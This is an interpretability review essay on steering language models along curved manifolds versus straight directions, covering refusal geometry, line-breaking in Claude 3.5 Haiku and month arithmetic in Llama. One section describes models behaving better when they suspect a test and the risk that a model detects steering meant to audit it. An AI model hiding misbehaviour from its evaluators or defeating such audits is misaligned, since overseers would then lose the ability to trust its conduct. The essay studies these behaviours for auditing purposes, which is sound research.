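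*Single Token Geometry 04*, a blog post by a proponent of a rival theory called Deep Manifold, makes a more basic criticism. It objects that Wurgaft and colleagues never define the manifold independently of the curve they fit, and that they give no mathematical reason why distances in activations and answers should match. The post argues from its own theory and offers no experiment against the result, but its first objection has some merit. A cubic spline can pass exactly through any seven averages, so a good fit at those points proves nothing about the space between them. The evidence about that space comes from steering through it and observing ordered answers. This is enough for a practical tool, but it doesn't explain why the curve is there.

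### Three tests for a steering method

Researchers have to measure separately whether a steering method produces natural output, whether it has the intended effect, and whether it has side effects. Suppose a developer wants a model to flatter its users less. If the steered model keeps writing the same kind of fluent flattery, its output is natural but the intervention has failed. If it stops flattering but gets worse at arithmetic, the intervention has had its intended effect and a side effect.

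Wurgaft and colleagues mostly measured naturalness. For the concept of age, the path learned by Oozeer and colleagues had the strongest effect but was the least natural, so a stronger effect does not always mean a more natural path, even for simple concepts. Neither team checked whether steering towards Thursday harmed the model's performance on unrelated tasks. The closest test was the grid experiment, in which moving along one coordinate left the other almost unchanged.

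*The Shape of Beliefs* reports another unwanted change caused by steering in a straight line. Steering a model's estimate of an average from 300 towards 700 this way made the predicted spread too large by the time the average reached 500. Steering along the manifold kept the spread close to its original value.

Natural output isn't always desirable for safety. Manifold steering moves a model between states it already reaches. If the model flatters its users in nearly all of those states, the behaviour its developers want may lie outside them. But activations far from those the model normally produces can lead to nonsense or untested behaviour. For instance, Bigelow and colleagues' belief account of steering failed at high steering strengths, where answers fell to chance.

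The concepts in these experiments were also unusually easy to work with. The researchers knew the order of the days in advance and could read the model's position on the curve from a single output token. Sycophancy shows up across a whole answer, and nobody has an ordered list of its values. Wurgaft and colleagues state that they have not tested refusal, sycophancy or persuasion, and they add "(were it to exist)" when they mention navigating the geometry of sycophancy. Their method may need a more complicated structure for such concepts, such as several manifolds combined.

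### Prompting as the method to beat

A developer can also change a model's behaviour by asking. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared prompting, fine-tuning and several ways of steering on Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. They took 500 concepts at a time from lists of SAE features, and tried to make the models bring each concept into their answers to ordinary instructions. A language model gave each answer a score of 0, 1 or 2 for the concept (C), for relevance to the instruction (I) and for fluency (F), which they combined as

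overall = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

with a total of zero if any score is zero. An answer that discusses the Golden Gate Bridge fluently but ignores the question scores 2, 0 and 2. Its plain average would be 1.33, but its overall score is 0. This prevents a method from winning by forcing the concept into everything.

In AxBench, prompting came first and fine-tuning second. Of the methods that change activations, only ReFT-r1, a direction that Wu and colleagues trained for the purpose, was competitive with them. Steering with SAE features worked less well than steering with the difference between the average activation with the concept and the average without it. One possible reason, from the earlier work on shattering, is that a feature may cover only part of a manifold. AxBench didn't test that explanation or include a method that fits manifolds.

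AxBench tested for side effects only in relevance and fluency. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 methods on the same two models and added tests of knowledge, mathematics, language understanding, social bias, truthfulness and resistance to jailbreaks. Among the methods that changed activations, any that expressed the concept more strongly than prompting also caused more side effects overall. The table gives some of the results for the smaller model on English prompts. Each column shows a change on a scale from 0 to 2.

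| Method | Gain in concept | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Fine-tuning (LoRA) | 1.08 | 0.30 | 0.03 |
| A-PSR, a learned direction with varying strength | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.21 |
| Difference of averages | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 |

Steering can therefore have a stronger effect than prompting, but for most methods, side effects grew along with the intended effect as the researchers increased the strength. A few weak interventions improved the model's performance on unrelated tests, but reversing the direction removed or reversed those gains. The effect on the concept usually carried over from English to prompts in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. However, the loss of relevance was greater in those languages for 11 of the 13 methods that worked well enough to compare, so testing only in English would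 have underestimated the harm.

Several of the 23 methods don't push activations in a fixed straight line. One rotates them, and others move them in many small steps whose direction depends on where the activation is. None of them beat prompting on the overall trade-off. These methods don't fit a curve to the ordered values of a concept, so the comparison doesn't rule out an advantage for manifold steering. But it does show that we can't assume a more flexible path will have fewer side effects. The concepts tested also favour prompting, since a model will readily mention a bridge if asked, but it might not drop a hidden objective on request.

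### The shape of refusal

Refusal is a better test for safety purposes, and researchers disagree about the geometry of its representation. Arditi and colleagues found in 2024 that a single direction was enough to control refusal. Wollschläger and colleagues later found several independent directions, as well as cones of directions. A cone contains every direction made by combining a few basic ones in positive amounts.

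*On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (Wang, Miehling and colleagues, 2026) defines the steering dimensionality of a behaviour as the smallest number of directions that control it reliably, beyond which adding more helps little. In Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B, refusal of harmful requests had a dimensionality of one, although different procedures produced distinct directions that controlled it about equally well. When the prompt told the model to decline every request, including harmless ones, even five directions didn't fully capture the refusal.

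These findings are compatible. If every direction in a cone leads to refusal, one is enough for control, but describing only that one leaves out the rest of the cone. *Genesis Steering* (2026) also summarises work reporting that a model can represent the harmfulness of a request separately from refusal. So an auditor who finds a direction that controls refusal still doesn't know everything that affects whether the model refuses.

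The case for manifold steering looks weak for refusal of harmful requests, because a cone consists of straight rays and a push along one of them stays inside the cone. Refusal in general might be curved, but it might also need more than five straight directions, or vary with the reason for declining. Wang and colleagues tested only flat subspaces, so their results can't distinguish between these possibilities.

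Graded traits may be more promising targets for this kind of steering. *Beyond the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) steers image generators along learned curves, which worked better than straight lines for attributes such as hair curliness. Over the full range of that attribute, about 25 per cent of the curve's variation was non-linear, and the share shrank over narrower ranges. If traits such as sycophancy behave similarly, a small correction could safely follow a straight line and only a large one would need the curve.

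*Curveball Steering* (2026) uses curved paths to steer safety-related behaviours in two small models, Llama-3.2-1B and Phi-3.5-mini. It maps activations into another space with a polynomial function, so that a straight path there corresponds to a curved one in the original space. If a concept's representation changes with the prompt, though, a single vector can't suit every input, and neither can a fixed manifold. *MetaSteer* (2026) addresses this by learning an intervention that varies with the context.

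### Steering a model away from suspecting a test

Auditors already use steering to check whether a model behaves well only because it suspects a test, as Anthropic's did with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* recounts that the features they steered against included one for fake or suspicious content. Misaligned behaviour rose as a result, either because the model had been hiding it from its testers, which is the more obvious explanation, or because the steering had damaged something else.

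Researchers can check whether steering had the intended effect by giving a model a harmless habit that reveals whether it believes it is being evaluated. *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models To Act Like They Are Deployed* describes a model whose training documents stated that it adds type hints (optional labels for kinds of data) to its Python code during evaluations but not in real use. Adding a steering vector during an evaluation made the model act as it does in real use. Because type hints have nothing to do with harm, this change is better evidence about the model's belief than a rise in bad behaviour.

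Side effects are harder to exclude. *Steering towards "automated grading" degrades alignment* studies a vector that runs from the idea of a human grader to that of an automated one. The researchers translated the vector into the words it promotes and found mostly code and computer vocabulary at the automated end and warmer words, such as "thoughtful", at the human end. Steering away from the idea of an automated test could therefore also make a model friendlier. If the model then treated users better, an auditor might attribute this to a changed belief about the test when the cause was a change of tone.

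Concepts also overlap less predictably. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) reports that steering GPT-OSS-20b with sycophancy features increased its awareness of being tested about as much as steering with scheming features did. An auditor who reduced sycophancy might therefore also change the model's awareness of being tested.

Awareness of a test may not be a single quantity. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* separates the thought that a user is testing the model's abilities from the thought that the user is testing its limits. In Qwen3-32B, compliance with requests was 24 to 46 percentage points higher when the written reasoning mentioned abilities. A vector that suppressed one thought more than the other could therefore change the model's behaviour without making it believe that the situation was real. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* found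 that the effect of steering test awareness on safety behaviour varied between models in size and even in direction.

Prompting also worked well in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), which uses a model that outputs a marker more often when the prompt presents the situation as an evaluation. Telling the model that the situation was not an evaluation reduced the marker's frequency to nearly zero, and steering vectors reduced it less. But another model might be more likely to treat such a statement as false, and an auditor would then have to rely on steering.

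A model might also notice the steering. In *Steering Awareness*, Fonseca Rivera (2025) fine-tuned seven models to report when someone had added a concept vector to their activations. The best model detected 95.5 per cent of additions and named the concept in 71.2 per cent of cases, with no false alarms. The fine-tuned models became easier to steer, even though they could detect it. But an auditor trying to hide a test from a model may fail if the model recognises the intervention.

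Manifold steering could be preferable in practice because a model might be less able to detect steering that produces activations of a kind it already produces. To try this, researchers would first have to fit a manifold for test awareness. A single scale from "real" to "test" would probably omit the difference between testing a model's abilities and testing its limits.

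## Testing a claim about a network's geometry

Researchers can fit a curve to almost any set of activations, and a clean ring in a plot looks convincing whether or not the model uses the ring. An auditor who wanted to rely on a manifold for test awareness, or for any other concept, would need better evidence than a plot. A reviewer could reasonably ask for the following, in this order:

1. The shape predicts data that the researchers didn't use to find it.
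2. Moving activations along the shape changes the model's behaviour as predicted.
3. The shape helps researchers foresee the model's mistakes.
4. Other researchers find the shape again, including in other models.
5. No simpler description does as well.

The line-breaking study by Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic is a good test case because it offers some evidence on each of these points.

### How Claude 3.5 Haiku breaks lines

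Emails, court rulings and source code often have a maximum line width. A model that continues such a text has to predict where each line ends, although tokens don't come with a character count. It has to count the characters since the last line break, subtract that count from the line width, and compare the remainder with the length of the next word. In one prompt, lines are limited to 50 characters, the current line has reached 42, and the next word is "aluminum". The word needs ten characters with its space and full stop, so Claude 3.5 Haiku starts a new line.

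Gurnee and colleagues wrapped ordinary prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters and averaged the layer 2 activations for each character count from 1 to 150. The averages lie on a twisting curve, and a six-dimensional subspace contains 95 per cent of their variance. The model stores line widths on a similar curve at the line-break tokens.

The model compares the two curves with attention heads, the units that make up its attention mechanism. A head scores each earlier token by taking the dot product of two vectors, one from each token. Suppose, to simplify, that both curves are circles, with count *i* at angle 2πi/N and width *k* at angle 2πk/N. If the head rotates the count circle forward by ε characters, the score is

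cos(2π(i + ε − k)/N)

which is highest when i = k − ε. With an ε of 5, the head attends most strongly to the line break when five characters are left, whatever the line width. If the model stored both numbers on straight lines, the score would be proportional to i × k, which keeps growing and has no peak near the end of the line.

One such head isn't precise enough, because it gives similar outputs with 5 characters left and with 17. After finding it, the researchers predicted that there must be others with different offsets, and then found them. Late in the network, the number of characters left and the length of the next word vary in nearly perpendicular directions, so a flat plane can separate the cases where the word fits from those where it doesn't.

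### A good probe that suggests the wrong shape

A linear probe on the activations after layer 1 accounts for 98.5% of the variation in the character count (R² = 0.985). If all counts from 1 to 150 were equally common, its typical error would be about five characters. The close fit suggests, but does not establish, that the model represents the count along a straight line.

But a probe can score this well even when the points lie on a curve. Suppose they lie on a helix of radius one that makes a single turn while rising by one unit. A probe that uses only the height recovers the count perfectly, although height accounts for only 8 per cent of the variance in the points' positions. The high score shows that the position along some direction rises steadily with the count, but not that the model doesn't use the other directions.

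Gurnee and colleagues also trained 150 classifiers, one for each count, which had the same typical error of five characters. Accuracy therefore doesn't help much in choosing between a line and a curve. Comparing the averages with each other gives better evidence. The averages for neighbouring counts point in similar directions, those for counts further apart point in partly opposite ones, and those for counts further apart still are slightly similar again, a pattern the researchers call ringing. If the averages lay on a straight ray from the origin, all 150 would point the same way.

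Ringing comes from fitting many distinguishable values into a few dimensions. The researchers started with vectors that each resembled only their neighbours, compressed them into five dimensions as faithfully as possible, and got the same ripples. We should therefore expect twists in the plot whenever a model compresses values this way. A helix in a plot is evidence of that compression, but it doesn't show what the model does with the helix.

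The researchers ran a stricter test of prediction at the end of the network. They found the separating plane from average activations, then used it to predict whether a line break followed individual tokens in real text. The plane scored 0.91, where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. Some of the remaining error comes from the model's uncertainty about the next word.

### Changing the count

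To test whether the model uses the count subspace, Gurnee and colleagues set it to zero in one early layer. Predictions got much worse when the next token was a line break and hardly changed otherwise. For comparison, they also removed a random subspace of the same size.

They then changed the count directly. In the "aluminum" prompt, they replaced the activation h with

h′ = h − μ₄₂ + μ_c

where μ₄₂ is the average activation at 42 characters and μ_c the average at some other count c. They did this at the last two tokens in three early layers. Changing only the six dimensions of the count subspace was enough to change whether the model broke the line.

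These experiments are good evidence that the model uses this subspace and that positions in it represent what the researchers think they represent. They are weaker evidence for the curve, since deleting the subspace would also remove a count stored on a straight line. A more direct test would change the model's activations only along the linear probe's direction. If this had little effect on the model's output, that would be evidence against the straight-line account.

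In Llama-3.1-8B, the count follows a helix in three dimensions of layer 5. In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) trained a small add-on to pull the model's activations towards an ideal helix, without rewarding it for correct line breaks. For comparison, they trained another add-on on line breaks in the usual way. They measured error as the number of characters by which a predicted break missed its target.

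| Version of Llama-3.1-8B | Fit to ideal helix (R²) | Average error (characters) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.69 | 13.5 |
| Trained on line breaks | 0.73 | 4.6 |
| Trained towards the helix | 0.93 | 7.3 |

Training the shape alone removed almost half of the error, but this isn't strong support for the geometric account, because most of the improvement must have come from other changes that the training made. Copying only the improved helix coordinates from either trained version into the original model reduced the error to 12.9 at best. The version with the neatest helix also wasn't the best at breaking lines.

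The helix still matters, because deleting its three dimensions raised the error sharply. But the experiment undermines the inference that a model with a cleaner shape performs better because the shape is cleaner. Someone who had seen only the first and last rows of the table might well have made that inference.

### Inputs that mislead the count

Gurnee and colleagues noticed that some of the counting heads also attend to the string "@@". This string is a delimiter in git diffs, which record changes to code, and a model might reasonably start counting from it. The researchers suspected that it would disrupt the count in ordinary prose. When they inserted it into the "aluminum" prompt without changing the length of the line, the model's prediction of a line break got worse.

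They then tried 180 two-character strings in the same positions. The model had originally given the line break a probability of 0.79. Most strings lowered this probability moderately and left the line break as the top prediction. A few lowered it much more, and nearly all of these were delimiters or other strings common in code. Strings that drew more attention away from the previous line break tended to lower the probability more. The trick also worked when the researchers asked the model directly which of two texts was shorter.

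Predictions like this would be useful to an auditor, but this one came from knowing which tokens the heads attend to. The curve's shape doesn't imply that "@@" should cause trouble, and a researcher with only a list of features and heads could have found the same weakness.

The geometry does suggest some specific failures. One boundary head doesn't distinguish 5 remaining characters from 17, so disabling the others should make the model confuse those two cases in particular, while still distinguishing both from, say, 10. There would be no reason to expect that pattern if the counter were just generally noisy. The experiment would be easy to run, and a success would be stronger evidence about the shape than the "@@" result is.

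### Repeating the study on open models

T-Tech repeated much of the analysis on openly available models, using 1,000 web documents wrapped at 150 characters. For each model, the table shows the layer where a linear probe worked best and the share of variance that three dimensions capture there.

| Model | Best layer | Probe R² | Variance in three dimensions | Line breaks predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
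| Gemma-2-9B | 11 | 0.87 | 94% | 78% |
| Qwen3-8B | 5 | 0.85 | 95% | 63% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5 | 0.79 | 97% | – |
| Pythia-160m | 3 | 0.74 | 95% | 36% |
| Pythia-410m | 6 | 0.72 | 97% | 64% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 18 | 0.49 | 98% | 64–75% (whole family) |
| GPT-2 | 6 | 0.36 | 79% | 12–20% (whole family) |

The models that break lines well mostly have a smooth curve with the counts in order, so the basic finding holds up, but many details differ from those in Claude 3.5 Haiku. None of the open models had its best layer among the first two, and in most of them three dimensions were enough, compared with six in Claude. In Llama and Gemma-2-9B, the sparse autoencoder features that varied most with position spanned nearly the same curve as the full activations. The match was looser in GPT-2.

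The probe scores also predict behaviour poorly. The two Pythia models have almost the same R², yet one predicts line breaks nearly twice as often as the other. Gemma-3-4B has a weak probe score although its family is good at the task. Some of the gap between Claude and the open models may come from differences in the text used, because R² depends on how widely the counts vary, and Gurnee and colleagues used 28 line widths while T-Tech used one.

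In Llama, Qwen and Gemma-2-9B, the curve makes one full turn in about 155 characters, suspiciously close to the width that T-Tech chose for the text. The models may adapt their curve to the width, but the method that picks the dimensions could also produce roughly one turn over whatever range of counts it receives. Running the same analysis on only the first 100 characters of each line would help to distinguish these explanations. If the curve then made a full turn in about 100 characters, the turn would be an artefact of the method.

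T-Tech acknowledges that its probes and plots provide only correlational evidence. Todd and colleagues added some causal evidence by deleting the curve in Llama, and they also cite a 2026 study that found similar helical mechanisms in countdown tasks. Together, these results support the fairly modest claim that several models represent the character count on a curve and at least two of them use it. The six dimensions and the early layers have been shown only in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

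### Ten features or one curve

Gurnee and colleagues found ten features, in a dictionary of 10 million, that provide a simpler description to compare with the curve. Each is active over its own range of character counts, such as roughly 35 to 55 for one and 45 to 65 for another. Usually two are active at once, and their relative strengths show where the count lies between them. Rebuilding the activations from these ten features alone gave almost the same curve, with slight kinks near each feature's direction.

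Gurnee and colleagues therefore regard the features and the manifold as two descriptions of the same object. The manifold is a curve that the features trace out as their strengths change, and each feature marks a place along it. We can also describe a boundary head's computation in two ways, either as rotating one curve against another or as a table of connections between count features and width features.

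The two descriptions can differ greatly in length. If there were ten features for the width as well, the table for one head would have up to 100 entries, while the geometric version would have only a rotation and an offset. Gurnee and colleagues call this extra length a complexity tax. A feature-based explanation may be true, but it makes the mechanism look more complicated than it is. They still consider any true and understandable explanation a considerable achievement.

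The curve is the simpler description here, but only for part of the mechanism. The researchers relied entirely on features for the steps that concern meaning, such as working out that the next word is "aluminum". Fitting a curve also took a lot of their time and required a quantity they could number from 1 to 150. They expect the approach to be difficult for concepts that are hard to put on a scale, and that includes most concepts that matter for safety.

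The researchers also needed the features to find the curve. They had first tried using only probes and interventions, and made almost no progress. They didn't know that the model tracks line width separately from the current count, or that it stores the width only at line breaks, and they were training one-dimensional probes. The features showed them which quantities to look for and where.

Even then, the researchers couldn't tell how the features differed by reading the passages that activated them. Dozens seemed related to line breaks, and their differences became clear only when the researchers tested them on artificial text with known line widths. An auditor who found a similar family of features for an unknown objective couldn't easily build such a test, since it requires a guess at what the features measure.

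### Adding months in base ten

A second case shows that a real shape can support a false account of how a model computes. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B answers "What month is six months after August?" by treating August as 8, adding 6 to get 14, and converting 14 to February. A ring of months could suggest that the model instead starts at August and moves halfway round the ring.

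The addition is geometric too, but it uses different circles. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a plain-language account of the work, explains that the model represents a number by its position on several circles at once. Each circle gives the remainder after division by a number such as 2, 5 or 10. For 8 + 6, the model computes

- 0 + 0 = 0 on the circle for 2
- 3 + 1 = 4 on the circle for 5
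- 8 + 6 = 14, which leaves 4, on the circle for 10

and so on for larger circles, which together identify 14.

The best evidence comes from copying activations between tasks. Feucht and colleagues copied the relevant part of the layer 18 activation from a question about months into a sum such as "3+5=". The model gave different numbers for 3 and 15. If it had computed the answer on the ring of months, these would be the same point, since both mean March. In over 60 per cent of cases it gave the predicted sum, or the sum plus 100 (114 instead of 14, for example), and it never answered with a month. Copying in the other direction, from "6+8=" into a question about months, made the model answer "February" about as reliably as it normally answers such questions.

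This account helps explain the model's mistakes. Todd and colleagues found that Llama answers every question correctly when the sum is 12 or less, and so already corresponds to a month, but gets only 36.3 per cent right over all sums up to 96. When Feucht and colleagues copied activations from questions that the model had answered wrongly, the correct sum came out 63 per cent of the time. For "twenty months after October", the model had often reached 30 but failed to convert it to June, an error that studying the ring would not have located.

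The ring of months does exist in Llama, both at the word "August" and, from about layer 22 onwards, at the end of the prompt. The ring at the end of the prompt appears after the model does the addition in layer 18. Wurgaft and colleagues steered along such rings in layer 28, so they were changing an answer that the model had already computed. Their intervention worked and is sound evidence about how the model represents answers, but it is not evidence that the model adds months by moving round the ring.

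Feucht and colleagues traced the addition to 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2 per cent of the neurons there. Switching them off cut accuracy on ordinary sums from 95 to 24 per cent. Switching off all the other neurons in that layer instead left accuracy at 86 per cent.

The steering evidence is weaker than the evidence from the copying experiments, which used activations of natural size. To change the model's answer by moving its activations around the number circles, the researchers had to make the circles ten times their natural size. At that strength the activations are far off-manifold, and the model may respond in ways that have little to do with its normal arithmetic. Goodfire calls the story "compelling, but incomplete" in a footnote to the steering demonstration, although it writes in the post's conclusion that "the proof is in the steering". Both sets of experiments tested only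 one model on additions involving months, weekdays and hours, and it is still unknown how the model turns 14 into February.

### Maps that can fit any algorithm

Copying experiments also have a weakness, because their results depend on how researchers match the network to an algorithm. To test whether a network carries out an algorithm, researchers need a map that picks out which part of an activation stands for each variable in the algorithm. They then swap that part between two inputs and check that the output changes as the algorithm predicts. Most researchers allow only linear maps. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that without this restriction, and under fairly weak assumptions, any network can be mapped to any algorithm for its task.

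The proof depends on a network's activations rarely losing information about the input. If every input produces a slightly different activation, a sufficiently flexible map can identify the input from its activation and return whatever the algorithm requires. The map then performs the algorithm's computation itself, so its success provides no evidence about the network.

The problem also arises in practice. Sutter and colleagues used sentences in which two people appear and one then gives something to the other, and the model has to name the recipient. Their algorithm had a single variable for the order of the names. With flexible maps, the swaps had the predicted effect on 100 per cent of the test examples, which were kept out of the map's training, even in Pythia language models with random weights, which can't do the task. Linear maps came close to a perfect score only in the fully trained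 model.

A worthless explanation can therefore pass the first two checks on the reviewer's list. This might seem to cast doubt on every manifold reported in the literature, since a curve is a non-linear description.

How researchers obtain the curve matters. Sutter and colleagues trained their maps to make the swaps succeed, so success was guaranteed if the maps were flexible enough. Wurgaft and colleagues first fitted their curve to the model's natural activations and then tested it by steering, as Goodfire did with the toy car. A smooth curve through seven weekday averages can't memorise thousands of inputs, and nothing in the fitting makes the model's answers change in calendar order when someone steers along the curve.

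I find this reply mostly convincing, but it protects some methods more than others.

Researchers still choose the layer, the number of dimensions and the type of curve, and they may try several combinations before one works. The learned steering paths of Oozeer and colleagues are less protected against spurious results, because training fits them to the model's answers. Feucht and colleagues also trained their maps to make swaps succeed, but the maps were linear, with at most 16 dimensions, and maps trained separately on different tasks worked between those tasks. Researchers can easily check any of these methods by running it on a copy of the network with random weights. If the shape works there too, it is an artefact of the method.

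### Subspaces with more than one use

The other mistake is to assume that a subspace holds only the concept researchers found in it. Under superposition, other features can share the same directions. Gurnee and colleagues warn in a footnote that deleting a subspace may also remove parts of those features. They think the risk is smaller for the character count, because the model needs it at nearly every token and other features can therefore rarely use the same directions without interference.

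Overlap by chance is usually small. In a space of 4,000 dimensions, a random direction has on average only 0.15 per cent of its squared length inside a given six-dimensional subspace. Concepts that vary with the one under study are a more serious problem. For example, the character count of a line rises with its number of tokens, so a subspace found by averaging over character counts could easily contain some information about both.

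Reassuringly, deleting the subspace for the count did little harm except at line breaks. A safety-relevant concept would need the same test on a wider range of tasks. If deleting a "deception" subspace stopped a model from lying but also made it worse at following the plot of a novel, the subspace might represent other people's false beliefs, with deception as only one of its uses.

### Statistical tests for features

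If a researcher checks 32,000 discrete features for a connection with some label, hundreds may appear connected by chance, and tests of geometric claims have the same problem. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) addresses it for features with knockoffs, a statistical method for limiting the share of false discoveries.

A knockoff is an artificial copy of a feature. It has the same correlations with the other features as the original does, but the researcher generates it without looking at the labels, so it can't contain any extra information about them. A regression then predicts the label from all the features and all the knockoffs together. Each feature *j* gets the score

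Wⱼ = |βⱼ| − |β̃ⱼ|

where βⱼ is the weight of the feature and β̃ⱼ the weight of its knockoff. If the feature adds nothing, either of the two is equally likely to get the larger weight, so useless features should have negative scores as often as positive ones. The number of strongly negative scores thus gives an estimate of how many strongly positive ones are flukes. For a target of 10 per cent, the method keeps features that score at least t, where t is the smallest value that satisfies

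(1 + number of features with W ≤ −t) / (number of features with W ≥ t) ≤ 0.1

Enkhbayar applied this method to the 512 most active of the 32,768 features in a dictionary for Pythia-70M, using 4,096 film reviews labelled positive or negative. The method kept 129 features at a threshold of 0.158. The formula implies that at most 11 features scored below −0.158.

The method guarantees that, on average, at most a tenth of the selected features are false. This guarantee depends on the knockoffs being good copies. Enkhbayar draws them from a normal distribution, but SAE feature activations are never negative and are often exactly zero. Enkhbayar also considers only the most active features, which leaves out rare ones.

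The test shows that a feature helps to predict a label on the text, not that the model uses the feature, so Enkhbayar goes too far in describing the selected features as genuine computational patterns. The test may also reject features that are pieces of a real manifold. If several overlapping features carry the same information about a concept, each adds little once the others are in the regression, and all of them could fail even though the model represents the concept clearly.

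In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng and colleagues test a theory about whole dictionaries instead of judging features one at a time. If models have a fixed set of basic features, then two dictionaries trained on different texts should share the features that are common in both texts. The researchers compared dictionaries trained on five collections of text and found that 26 to 59 per cent of the features matched. At most 15 per cent of principal components, the directions of greatest variance in each collection, matched. The prediction could have failed, which makes this better evidence than a set of plausible labels. However, the theory holds only for a suitable sparsity setting, so a defender could blame a failed prediction on the setting.

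Peng and colleagues also offer a rival explanation of manifolds, showing that features with unrelated directions can produce a curve if they tend to be active together. For example, if each month has its own direction, perpendicular to the others, a date near the end of January might activate both "January" and "February". If the other months overlap in the same way, the averages for successive dates trace a closed loop, although the directions themselves are not arranged in a circle. The researchers recovered curves for dates and colours this way from small sets of features.

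Researchers can tell the two explanations apart by checking the angles between the feature directions. Perpendicular directions would favour Peng and colleagues' explanation, but the ten count features in Claude 3.5 Haiku are not perpendicular. Their directions show the same ringing as the average activations, so overlapping activity can't be the whole explanation there. Peng and colleagues' explanation could still be right for dates and colours, but they have so far tested it only on embedding models, not on the residual stream of a model that writes text.
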